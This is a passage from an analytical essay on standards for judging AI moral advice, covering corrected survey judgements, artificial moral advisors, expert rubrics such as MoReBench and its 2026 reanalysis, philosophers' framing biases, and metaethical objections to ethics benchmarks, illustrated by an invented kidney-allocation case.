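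Savulescu and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine survey of driverless cars, using utilitarianism, contractualism and a strict Kantian view. Rawls's version of contractualism favours the rule that people would choose if they didn't know which person in the case they would be. The strict Kantian view holds that human dignity requires treating everyone equally, without trading some people's rights for others' benefit.

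| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict Kantian view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young over the old | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Spare women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

The paper rejects the public's view about women and men because it conflicts with the theories, but counts the public's view on saving more lives as evidence against the Kantian theory. In support, it cites an earlier study in which 107 of 109 people would save five lives over one and the other two would toss a coin. The same study suggests why age needs more thought. Participants gave priority to patients who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41.

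The method now has institutional backing. Bauer (2026) relays a job advertisement for CREST-SG, a national research programme in Singapore named after collective reflective equilibrium. Savulescu helps lead the programme, which studies AI among other subjects.

### Holding people to their own standards

Giubilini and Savulescu's *artificial moral advisor* corrects a person's judgement using her own values. The user tells the software what she cares about, or it infers her principles from her answers to questions. It then gathers the relevant facts, ranks her options by how well they fit those principles, and leaves the decision to her. For example, if she wants to avoid harming animals, it could find a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food.

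The advisor is consistent and unemotional, like Firth's observer, and it favours nobody unless the user tells it to. But its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two users with different principles can get opposite advice about the same case.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to surprise people, and think this is useful. If a committed utilitarian learns that her principles require her to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. The advisor would thus help her towards reflective equilibrium. Researchers have begun to build such systems, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models.

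### A constructed case: the drinker with an inherited illness

The following case and its numbers are invented. Anna is 45 and had five drinks a day before her diagnosis. Ben is 55 and had one drink a month. They are otherwise alike, and both need the same kidney. Of 100 respondents, 30 choose Anna and 70 choose Ben. The researchers then tell everyone that Anna's kidney disease is inherited and that alcohol did not cause it. After learning this, 25 people switch from Ben to Anna and nobody switches to Ben, so 55 now choose Anna and 45 choose Ben.

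Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method would treat the first answers of those 25 people as products of ignorance if they agree that the cause of the illness is relevant. The model would use their second answers to predict their choices in similar cases. The method would not correct the other 45 people's answers, because most participants in the team's real surveys said that alcohol abuse should count, whether it came before or after the diagnosis. Some of the 45 may also believe that Anna will damage the new kidney, so the researchers could give them medical evidence on that question and ask again.

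Collective reflective equilibrium would discard all 100 first answers at the screening stage, because the respondents lacked a relevant fact. The deliberators would then consider why 45 people still penalise Anna. A utilitarian would count her past drinking only if it affected how much good the transplant would do. A contractualist might consider what patients deserve, but Anna did not cause her illness. A strict Kantian would ignore her drinking. So the deliberators would probably reject a penalty for drinking as such. If alcohol had caused the illness, the theories might well disagree. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject.

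A referendum on whether drinkers should have lower priority could not separate these possibilities. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu make a similar point about personal responsibility for health in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, arguing that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

The artificial moral advisor would use the surgeon's values instead of the respondents'. Suppose she has told it that patients who caused their own illness should have lower priority, and her first reaction is to choose Ben. The advisor would find the diagnosis in Anna's records and point out that the surgeon's principle doesn't count against Anna. But if the surgeon had said that heavy drinkers should always come last, the advisor would recommend Ben, unless its designers had ruled out that principle.

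### Predicting what a patient would want

A surgeon's personal values are a poor basis for choosing between Anna and Ben, because the result would depend on who was on duty. A patient's own values are a much better basis for deciding how doctors treat her. If she is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, and relatives are often wrong. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients about treatment in hypothetical situations and asked the people who would decide for them, mostly relatives, to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when patients had chosen the decision-maker or had discussed their wishes beforehand.

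Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a statistical aid in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, and record characteristics such as age and sex. A computer would then use the answers of people similar to an unconscious patient to estimate what she would want.

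The patient may differ from people like her. If 80% of them would refuse a ventilator, the best guess is that she would too, but that guess will be wrong for one patient in five. It also ignores her reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. The paper argued for building such a system but did not report a test of one. Her emails may not mention ventilators, and the model might then fall back on what people typically say, which could again be wrong for a patient who differs from them.

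Even so, researchers can check these predictors more directly than they can check a model of an ideal observer. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, note that a good decision in diagnostic imaging means diagnosing cancer if and only if the patient has it. There is a similar standard for preference predictors, because researchers can compare their predictions with the answers of patients who can still speak. But those answers are uncorrected. A healthy person imagining life on a ventilator may be misinformed about it, and doctors would have to decide whether to follow the wish she expressed or the one she would have had with better information.

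### Who decides what counts as a correction?

Critics can object that correcting moral judgements already requires moral judgement. The researchers in the constructed case told respondents what had caused Anna's illness. They could also have said that alcoholism runs in her family, or that Ben has three children. Each fact might change votes, and the researchers need a view about what matters morally to choose among them. Firth avoided the problem by giving his observer every fact, but no survey can do that. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that a working advisor needs some test of relevance, and leave the choice of test to the user.

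Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly reply that the researchers apply the participants' standards and not their own, because the participants say which features should count and whether the new information is relevant. This works well for race, gender, religion and wealth, which the vast majority of their participants wanted to exclude, but less well for criminal records, mental health and the number of dependents, on which participants disagreed. The participants' statements about what should count are also raw survey answers, so they may reflect the same ignorance and prejudice as the choices they are supposed to correct.

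Some corrections require a moral decision that can't be made from the data alone. If a participant gives more weight to drinking when she sees nine features than when she sees three, she may be confused, or she may reasonably think that drinking matters more in combination with something else. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that these can be hard to tell apart. Savulescu and colleagues face a similar difficulty with disability. Earlier research by one of them found that people always chose to save a non-disabled person over a disabled one, even when the disability was mild. This preference is a prejudice to remove at the screening stage if disability is not in itself a disadvantage, but it may deserve consideration if some disabilities do make life worse. The screeners can't decide whether to remove it without taking a side in that moral debate.

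Screening can also miss errors. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine preferences to be fairly robust, partly because participants gave the same answers whether they saw pictures or read text. But Bigman and Gray had shown a year earlier that the preference for saving women was largely a product of the forced choice. Comparing the preferences with ethical theories still removed it, which shows the value of a second check. That check will miss a distorted answer, however, if the answer happens to fit the theories.

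Another proposed check is to compare what people say with what they do, which also requires choosing a standard. Savulescu and colleagues report that fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive one do so. They conclude that survey answers which conflict with behaviour are a limited basis for policy. But people often act under fear, pressure or exhaustion. The surgeon's choice at 3 a.m. was also behaviour, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct it.

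Defenders can answer that every method relies on moral judgement somewhere. Savulescu and colleagues point out that ethical theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, and that philosophers are also susceptible to framing effects, which are changes of verdict caused by wording alone. That is a fair reply to anyone who hopes for a standard free of moral assumptions, but it doesn't make all corrections equally safe. Telling people a fact they agree is relevant requires very few assumptions, whereas removing a preference because it is prejudiced requires assuming an answer to the question the survey was meant to help with.

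### Verdicts that nobody has given

A corrected judgement may also be one that no actual person holds. Suppose that learning the cause of Anna's illness raises her share of the vote from 30% to 55%, and that in a separate experiment a simpler description raises it from 30% to 40%. Adding the two effects gives 65%, but no group has had both the information and the simpler description. The researchers could test that combination on a new group, but not the complete correction, because nobody is fully informed and free of every bias.

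Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, drawing on research in psychology, that people have no single stable set of moral values. People work out their values as they need them, and the result depends on the situation and the available options. A user can therefore never tell an advisor her "true" values without bias, and any values she does state may soon be out of date. A person who has just watched a video of a police killing, for example, may give racial justice more weight than she did a week earlier.

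If Liu and colleagues are right, there may be no definite answer to what a person would judge under ideal conditions in close cases, and those are the cases on which a transplant team mainly needs advice. Their evidence is less of a problem where people's views are steady. For example, few participants are likely to change their minds and decide that race should affect who gets a kidney.

The replies depend on keeping a person in charge. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give the surgeon a model of her own corrected judgements. If its answer matched her choice, she could be more confident, and if it differed, she would have a reason to think again or consult the ethics committee. They compare this with following a satellite navigation system against one's instincts. The comparison is too favourable to the model, because a driver soon finds out whether she has reached the right address,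 while a surgeon may never learn whether she chose the right patient. Still, advice can be worth considering even if nobody has endorsed it, as long as the surgeon can see the reasons for it. Those reasons should be easier to see because the model relies on features that people recognise, such as age and urgency.

For public policy, Savulescu and colleagues would leave the final decision to the democratic process. Citizens could then reject a corrected verdict they found unacceptable. This protects the decision's legitimacy, but it also lets the public overrule a corrected verdict on the basis of uncorrected judgements.

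### When the user's own values are bad

An AI advisor that follows its user's values will follow bad values too. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that their advisor would work equally well for a saint or a psychopath, and they propose *moral filters*, limits that a group of moral experts would build into the software. Within those limits, users could follow Catholic, utilitarian or other principles. They compare this to a liberal society, which lets people live by different values but enforces some basic rules on everyone.

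The filters weaken the claim that the advisor holds people only to their own standards. They are also hard to write. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule against racial discrimination, which could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. The experts would have to decide whether such support counts as discrimination, and people who are committed to racial equality disagree about that.

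Giubilini and Savulescu would also stop the advisor from recommending that anyone kill or steal. They accept that its advice would then be unreliable in the few cases where killing is justified, but consider such cases too rare to matter much in everyday life. But doctors in intensive care units regularly have to decide whether to withdraw a ventilator from a dying patient. Most legal systems that allow this don't treat it as killing, but some people do, so the designers of the filter would have to settle that dispute before the advisor could help with the decision.

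## The view that experts' analyses should be the standard

Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts limit what their advisor can recommend. Other researchers give experts the larger role of defining good advice on a case. In the most developed version of this view, experts write down what a good analysis of the hospital's choice between its two patients must cover, such as how long each patient would benefit and whether the 30-year-old's drinking could damage the new kidney. A system does well if its advice covers those points, whichever patient it recommends.

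The philosopher Peter Singer gave the classic defence of moral expertise in his short 1972 paper "Moral Experts". He was replying to the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who had said that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer answered that moral expertise doesn't depend on special information. To reach a sound view on a moral question, a person has to gather the facts, work out which of them matter, combine them with her principles and watch for bias in her own favour. Philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, know the main moral concepts and theories, and can work on such questions full time. Singer therefore expected them to reach sound conclusions more often than other people, though not always.

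In the kidney case, an ethicist would probably notice that "drinkers deserve less" and "drinkers would benefit less" are separate arguments, and that only the second depends on medical evidence. A survey participant who spends 15 seconds on the choice could easily confuse the two. The ethicist can also write down her reasons so that a doctor or patient can check them. But she may know little about kidneys, so a hospital would want doctors among its experts too.

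### Deferring to an expert

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that people who defer on moral questions lose something even if the expert is right. She describes a woman who starts to wonder whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend, and accepts the friend's word that it is. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills uses "moral understanding" to mean a grasp of the reasons that lets a person explain a verdict in her own words and judge similar cases correctly. Someone without it can't justify her actions to the people they affect. She also can't do the right thing for the right reasons, which Hills considers part of being a good person.

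Hills does not object to people taking advice, as long as they use it in their own thinking. Her argument therefore counts against a system that only names a patient, but much less against one that explains what is at stake in the choice.

The argument is also weaker when someone else bears the consequences. The patient who doesn't get the kidney has a stronger interest in the surgeon choosing rightly than in the surgeon understanding why. Still, the surgeon's understanding matters, because she will have to explain her decision to that patient and may face a slightly different case next month.

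### How an expert rubric works

*MoReBench* is the largest attempt to turn experts' analyses into a test. Its 1,000 cases include everyday requests for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, and cases in which an AI system must act on its own. The team recruited 53 experts, of whom 64% had a doctorate. The others had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each case, an expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 *criteria*, which are points that a good analysis should make or avoid. A second expert reviewed the rubric and could edit it. The finished rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total.

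Each criterion has a weight from +3, for a critically important point, down to −3, for a critically harmful one. An answer earns a criterion's weight by making a point that it should make or by avoiding one that it shouldn't. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

score = Σ |*w*ⱼ| *s*ⱼ / Σ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *s*ⱼ is 1 if the answer does what the expert wanted and 0 if it doesn't.

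Here is a shortened, invented rubric for the kidney case, applied to an invented answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer do this? | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares how long each patient would benefit | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Asks whether drinking would harm the new kidney | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Explains how to weigh years gained against equal treatment | +3 | No | 0 |
| Treats past drinking as a reason for punishment | −2 | No | 2 |

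The answer earns 7 of the 10 available points and scores 70%. It could do so while recommending either patient.

Grading every answer by hand would be slow, so a language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether each answer meets each criterion. To test the model, the team had two experts independently grade answers to 100 cases. The experts mostly agreed with each other. On the group of answers where it did worst, the model scored about 76% against their grades, using a measure that penalises both wrongly giving and wrongly refusing credit. A stronger model scored 77%, but cost 80 times as much to run.

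The team also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, some experts wrote a high-quality answer defending one choice, and others wrote one defending the opposite choice. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within what chance would produce. This suggests that the rubrics don't strongly favour either conclusion. It also shows that good expert answers of around 500 words miss much of what other experts want to see.

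The models tested in 2025, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations. On average, their reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about harmful advice and 48% of those about how the considerations fit together. The 48% comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 41.5%. Scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict scores on these cases.

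### Comparing philosophers with other people

An expert standard makes most sense if experts analyse cases better than other people do. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six language models and members of the public to say which features of a case mattered, how much and why, then to reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Other members of the public compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one on each of these five tasks.

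The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, and every model did at least as well as the human respondents on every task. For the second, the team prepared 12 new cases that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models did worse than the public at finding the important facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that a neatly written case is easier to analyse because the irrelevant facts have already been left out.

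The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers who specialised in ethics. Their answers did not differ significantly from the public's on any of the five tasks, which surprised the team.

The experiment doesn't show that training in ethics makes no difference. The philosophers' answers came from only nine people. Kilov and colleagues had picked the best human answer to each case, so the philosophers were compared with the most thoughtful members of the public rather than typical ones. The experiment was also designed to detect a preference of about 60 to 40, so it could have missed a smaller advantage. Finally, the assessors had no training in ethics, so if philosophers notice things that most people overlook, the assessors may not have given them credit for it.

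### The reanalysis of MoReBench

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* made models look worse than they are because it gave experts and models different tasks. The experts had to list everything a good analysis might cover, whereas the models had to write a single analysis, which can be good without covering everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each case. Lazar had also worked on *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, which were more sceptical about models.

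They then asked the benchmark's automated judge whether each point in the human rubric also appeared in the model's. On a random sample of 100 cases, the models' rubrics captured far more of the experts' points than the same models' ordinary answers did:

| Model | Share of the human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
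| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Four much smaller models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the considerations that experts raise. But if a very small model can capture almost as much as the best ones, the test may be easy to pass. The judge only had to find the same underlying point somewhere in a long list, and general entries such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match many specific points.

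In the second analysis, Zhu and Lazar looked for points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They counted a point only if neither a measure of textual similarity nor a language model, GPT-5.4, found a counterpart in the other rubric. Across 11 models and 100 cases, they found 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the experts had made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had chosen the cases in which the experts seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio would probably be higher in a random sample.

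In one case, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric mentioned that the other band members might be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric added that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias him and that he could consult his editor. All four points are sensible, and an analysis that included them all would be better than one based on either rubric alone.

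However, much of the models' advantage came from general advice about how to reason. Of their 5,748 extra points, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, which includes presenting both sides fairly and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts had 542 such points. Without this category, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The two sides were almost level on consequences, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the experts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

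### Rewriting the experts' criteria

Zhu and Lazar's third analysis is about how the experts worded their criteria. The benchmark's instructions had told them to include points that most good answers would make, and not to tie a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and proposed a new version of any that broke it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

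One original criterion required an answer to explain that a patient who refuses medication leaves her therapist with no clear way forward. A good answer might never mention the therapist's position, so failing it for that seems harsh. The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing, such as the effect on other treatment options. Zhu and Lazar have a strong case that the original scores partly measured whether a model gave the same argument as one particular expert.

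The new scores are harder to interpret, because almost any relevant answer can satisfy a general criterion. Five models were scored separately on the changed criteria, and they now met nearly all of them. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the whole rewritten test, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. Either the small model is almost as good at moral analysis, or the test can no longer distinguish good analysis from adequate analysis. In the kidney case, "considers fairness" would be a fairer criterion than one that names a particular theory of fairness, but a much shallower answer could also meet it.

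The figure of 44% also depends on how strictly a judge applies the rule. In a check on 100 cases, GPT-5.4 passed 52% of the human criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 57% and Kimi K2.5 passed 70%. All three failed the same criterion in only 24% of cases. They all passed a larger share of the criteria written by AI systems, but the judges are AI systems themselves and may prefer the way such systems write. A better test would have philosophers grade a mixed set of criteria without knowing who wrote them.

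Neither rubric measures how well a model weighs the considerations it lists. A system could mention age, drinking, cancer, fairness and the surgeon's duties, and then recommend a patient for reasons that don't follow from any of them. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics don't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis. This is a serious gap for decision support, since the transplant team probably knows the main considerations already and needs help weighing them.

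### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

Another way to compare a model with an expert is to ask people whose advice is better. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, comparing GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reported when the study first appeared that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

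According to Scientific American, the early version claimed that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", but the published title refers only to *perceived* expertise. The raters had no answer key, so they could only report how good the advice seemed. Advice can seem good because it is fluent, warm or close to what the reader already believes. If most raters thought that drinkers deserved less, they might well rate advice higher if it penalised the 30-year-old for drinking.

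A similar dispute followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), in which people rated a model's moral explanations above those written by students. Aharoni et al. doubt that the model had moral intelligence, and compare it to psychopaths, who can also tell moral rules from conventions. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's style.

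The ratings also can't settle whether experts should be the standard. If the public could reliably recognise the best moral advice, its judgement would be a good enough standard without the experts. If it can't, a high public rating doesn't show that a model has matched an expert. The study does show that many people may come to trust a chatbot's moral advice as much as a philosopher's, which makes it more important to have another way to check that advice.

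### Philosophers' own biases

Singer's argument would be much weaker if philosophical training did not protect people from obvious errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question described two programmes for responding to a disease expected to kill 800 people. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. Some participants read the same options described by the number of people who would die.

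The wording made a large difference to both groups' answers. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question was about deaths, and 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. One possible defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the effect of the wording changed when people had just seen a similar question worded the other way.

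The order of the questions mattered too. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar by sacrificing one person. In one case, someone diverts the boxcar towards the victim, and in the other, someone pushes or drops the victim into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% of those who saw the diversion first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 56% of those who saw it second.

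Encouraging philosophers to reflect did not make them less susceptible. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the effects were just as large. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew these puzzles, claimed expertise in them or said that their views were stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, and still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist such influences. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later research has confirmed their findings.

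Tobia et al. point out that defending experts' verdicts against these results requires showing that philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In 2013 they found that philosophers' judgements, like other people's, depended on whether a case described their own conduct or someone else's. The effect was about as large in both groups but went in opposite directions, so philosophers' intuitions were different but no more reliable.

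This evidence counts most against using experts' verdicts as an answer key. If rewording a case can reverse the majority view among philosophers, a hospital that asked a panel of them to choose between its two patients might get a different answer depending on how someone described the case. The evidence counts less against rubrics, because an expert can list the relevant considerations without choosing a patient. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments, which is closer to what writing a rubric requires.

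But order might affect rubrics too. An expert who gives one criterion +3 and another +1 is judging their importance, and her judgement might depend on which she thinks of first. Judgements about general principles can shift as well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether it is better or worse to harm one person face to face in order to help several. Of those who had read about someone dropping the victim through a trapdoor, 32% said that face-to-face harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about someone pushing him by hand. A benchmark team could check for such effects by having several experts weight the same criteria in different orders. The second expert who reviewed each *MoReBench* rubric saw what the first had written, so that review was not an independent check.

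### Which experts?

Experts also disagree for reasons other than bias. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice approximated what one person would have said. Another ethicist might have rejected some of her verdicts, or even her four duties.

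A rubric can include points from several moral theories, so it accommodates disagreement better. In the kidney case, one expert could add a criterion about years of life gained and another could add one about equal treatment. They would still have to agree on the weights, and a utilitarian and a Kantian might never do so. The choice of experts therefore affects the scores. About 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. A panel from elsewhere might have given more weight to family duties or religious obligations, which could have changed a model's score even if its advice stayed the same.

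## The view that no set of human judgements should be the standard

If a system's score depends on who sets the standard, the score may not measure how ethical the advice is at all. Some philosophers think this applies to any standard based on human judgements, including expert judgements and corrected judgements.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) give the fullest argument for this view. LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University and Luccioni works for the AI company Hugging Face. They released an early version as *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) and kept the title for the final one. The argument has four steps:

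1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with a ground truth, so a benchmark of ethics needs true answers to moral questions.
2. Such answers exist only if *moral realism* is correct, meaning that there are moral facts which don't depend on anyone's opinion.
3. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, so AI researchers aren't entitled to assume it.
4. Nobody can therefore benchmark how ethical an AI system is.

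The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If researchers aren't entitled to assume moral realism, they can't be sure that an ethics benchmark works, but it might still work. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore need a fallback argument in case moral realism is true, and theirs concerns situations too rare for any test to include.

### Moral realism and its rivals

A moral realist thinks that "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes, much as "this kidney is a match" is. Other philosophers reject this in different ways, with different consequences for testing. The table applies each view to the claim that the hospital's 30-year-old should get the kidney.

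| View | Status of the claim | What a benchmark could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | True or false, whatever anyone thinks | Fit with the moral facts, if people can discover them |
| Relativism | True or false relative to a society's conventions | Fit with those conventions |
| Constructivism | True if people would accept it under fair conditions | Fit with what they would accept |
| Emotivism | Neither true nor false, because it expresses an attitude | Fit with people's attitudes |
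| Error theory | False, because there are no moral facts | Fit with what people believe |

LaCroix and Luccioni accept that the alternatives to moral realism have their own standards, which weakens the claim that a benchmark of ethics has to assume moral realism. If what is right in a society depends on its conventions, a careful survey of those conventions measures what is right there. The survey would be difficult, because people may answer a questionnaire differently from how they expect others to behave, and a city hospital may treat patients from communities with different conventions. These difficulties would make the ground truth harder to measure, but it would still exist.

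A constructivist can also supply a standard. Under Rawls's contractualism, for example, it would be the rule people would choose if they didn't know which patient they would be. Nobody has ever had to choose that way, so the answer is hard to discover, but the kidney case could still have a right answer that depends entirely on human judgement.

Rejecting moral realism can strengthen the case for using human judgements, since there would be no independent moral facts for people to get wrong. LaCroix considers this reply in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* and grants that survey data would then be the closest anyone could come to measuring ethical behaviour. He answers that researchers usually claim more than this, because they measure how well a system matches people's opinions and then describe the system as ethical.

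This is a fair complaint about labelling. In one of LaCroix and Luccioni's examples, a company advertises its self-driving car as more ethical than a competitor's because the car scored well on the Moral Machine data. Buyers might trust the car more than they should. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer a convenient test, because few people would buy a car that would kill its passenger to save five pedestrians, even if that was the right choice. However, a misleading label can be fixed by making it accurate, and some researchers are already careful about this. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges that the subjectivity of moral reasoning can make definitions of ground truth inconsistent.

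### Whether a benchmark needs moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if there are no moral facts, labels about morality have nothing to be accurate about. They consider the objection that unicorns don't exist, yet a tester can check whether a program tells pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras. They reply that the pictures exist and that people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn.

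But according to this reply, labels for unicorns are accurate because people agree about them. If so, agreement should also be enough for the moral cases people agree about, such as the choice between the best-liked and least-liked patients in the kidney survey.

A benchmark can also test whether a model can work out what a stated theory implies, without assuming that the theory is correct. An examiner can mark an essay on what utilitarianism implies even if she rejects utilitarianism. Kierans and colleagues want more tests of this kind, but point out that researchers have no shared record of each theory's principles and how they apply. Each team writes its own version, so a model could do well on one team's account of utilitarianism and badly on another's. A shared record would make scores from different teams' tests comparable.

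The demand that researchers settle the status of moral facts first may also be too strict. Doctors haven't settled that question, yet they refuse to sell kidneys to the highest bidder. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves call it ethically problematic to build image programs that swap women's trousers for miniskirts. If they are entitled to that judgement, a tester seems entitled to mark down a system whose answers conflict with it. They could reply that a score looks like a measurement, so people trust it more than they would an opinion. That is a good reason to report scores cautiously, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

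Clear cases therefore count against the claim that benchmarking ethics is impossible, but they are much less useful for choosing an adviser. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models agreed with common sense in unambiguous moral cases. A test that most systems pass can identify a very bad one, but it can't rank those that pass.

### What dilemmas are for

Many benchmarks borrow dilemmas from philosophy, which LaCroix considers a misuse. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The boxcar cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers are versions of it. Most people would divert the vehicle towards one person to save five, but would not push someone into its path. Foot suggested that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. She was writing about abortion, and used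 trolleys because readers were less likely to have firm opinions about them.

LaCroix argues that comparing the two cases shows only that if someone's reactions to them differ, a certain principle explains why. The comparison doesn't establish which act is right, so a tester who gives a system a point for diverting the trolley is wrongly treating a tool for exploring moral theories as a source of correct answers.

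LaCroix also claims that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, which is harder to defend. A case can be useful to philosophers because it is difficult and still have a right answer. He accepts in a footnote that dilemmas could be used to check a system if utilitarianism had turned out to be correct. His objection therefore depends on how much people know about morality as well as on why philosophers invented the cases. It also applies less to real decisions like the hospital's, because nobody devised that choice to test a theory and one of the two patients has to get the kidney.

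Philosophers' use of dilemmas suggests a better test. They change one detail at a time until their reaction changes, and a tester could do the same with an AI system. If the system's advice switches from one patient to the other when the tester changes only how much the patients drank, then drinking affects the advice, and the tester can ask whether it should.

### Situations that no test includes

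LaCroix and Luccioni's fallback argument is meant to work even if there are moral facts. The world contains far more situations than any set of examples, so a system in use for long enough will encounter some that its designers never considered. A chess program can only lose the game when this happens, but a car or a medical system can injure someone. They conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible with current methods.

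Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 kidney cases, drawn at random from those that hospitals face, and passes them all. If its failure rate is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.003, so the tester can be fairly confident that the system fails on no more than about 3 cases in 1,000. But if a million people consult it, that still allows about 3,000 failures. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of case missing from the pool, such as a patient who has changed her mind about the operation.

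An ethics benchmark can't cover every decision a system will face, which is a serious reason not to treat a high score as proof that the system is safe. But tests of medical diagnosis can't cover every illness a doctor will meet either, and they still give some evidence about who should practise. Incomplete coverage is therefore a weak reason to call ethics benchmarks impossible.

### Fit with named people's values

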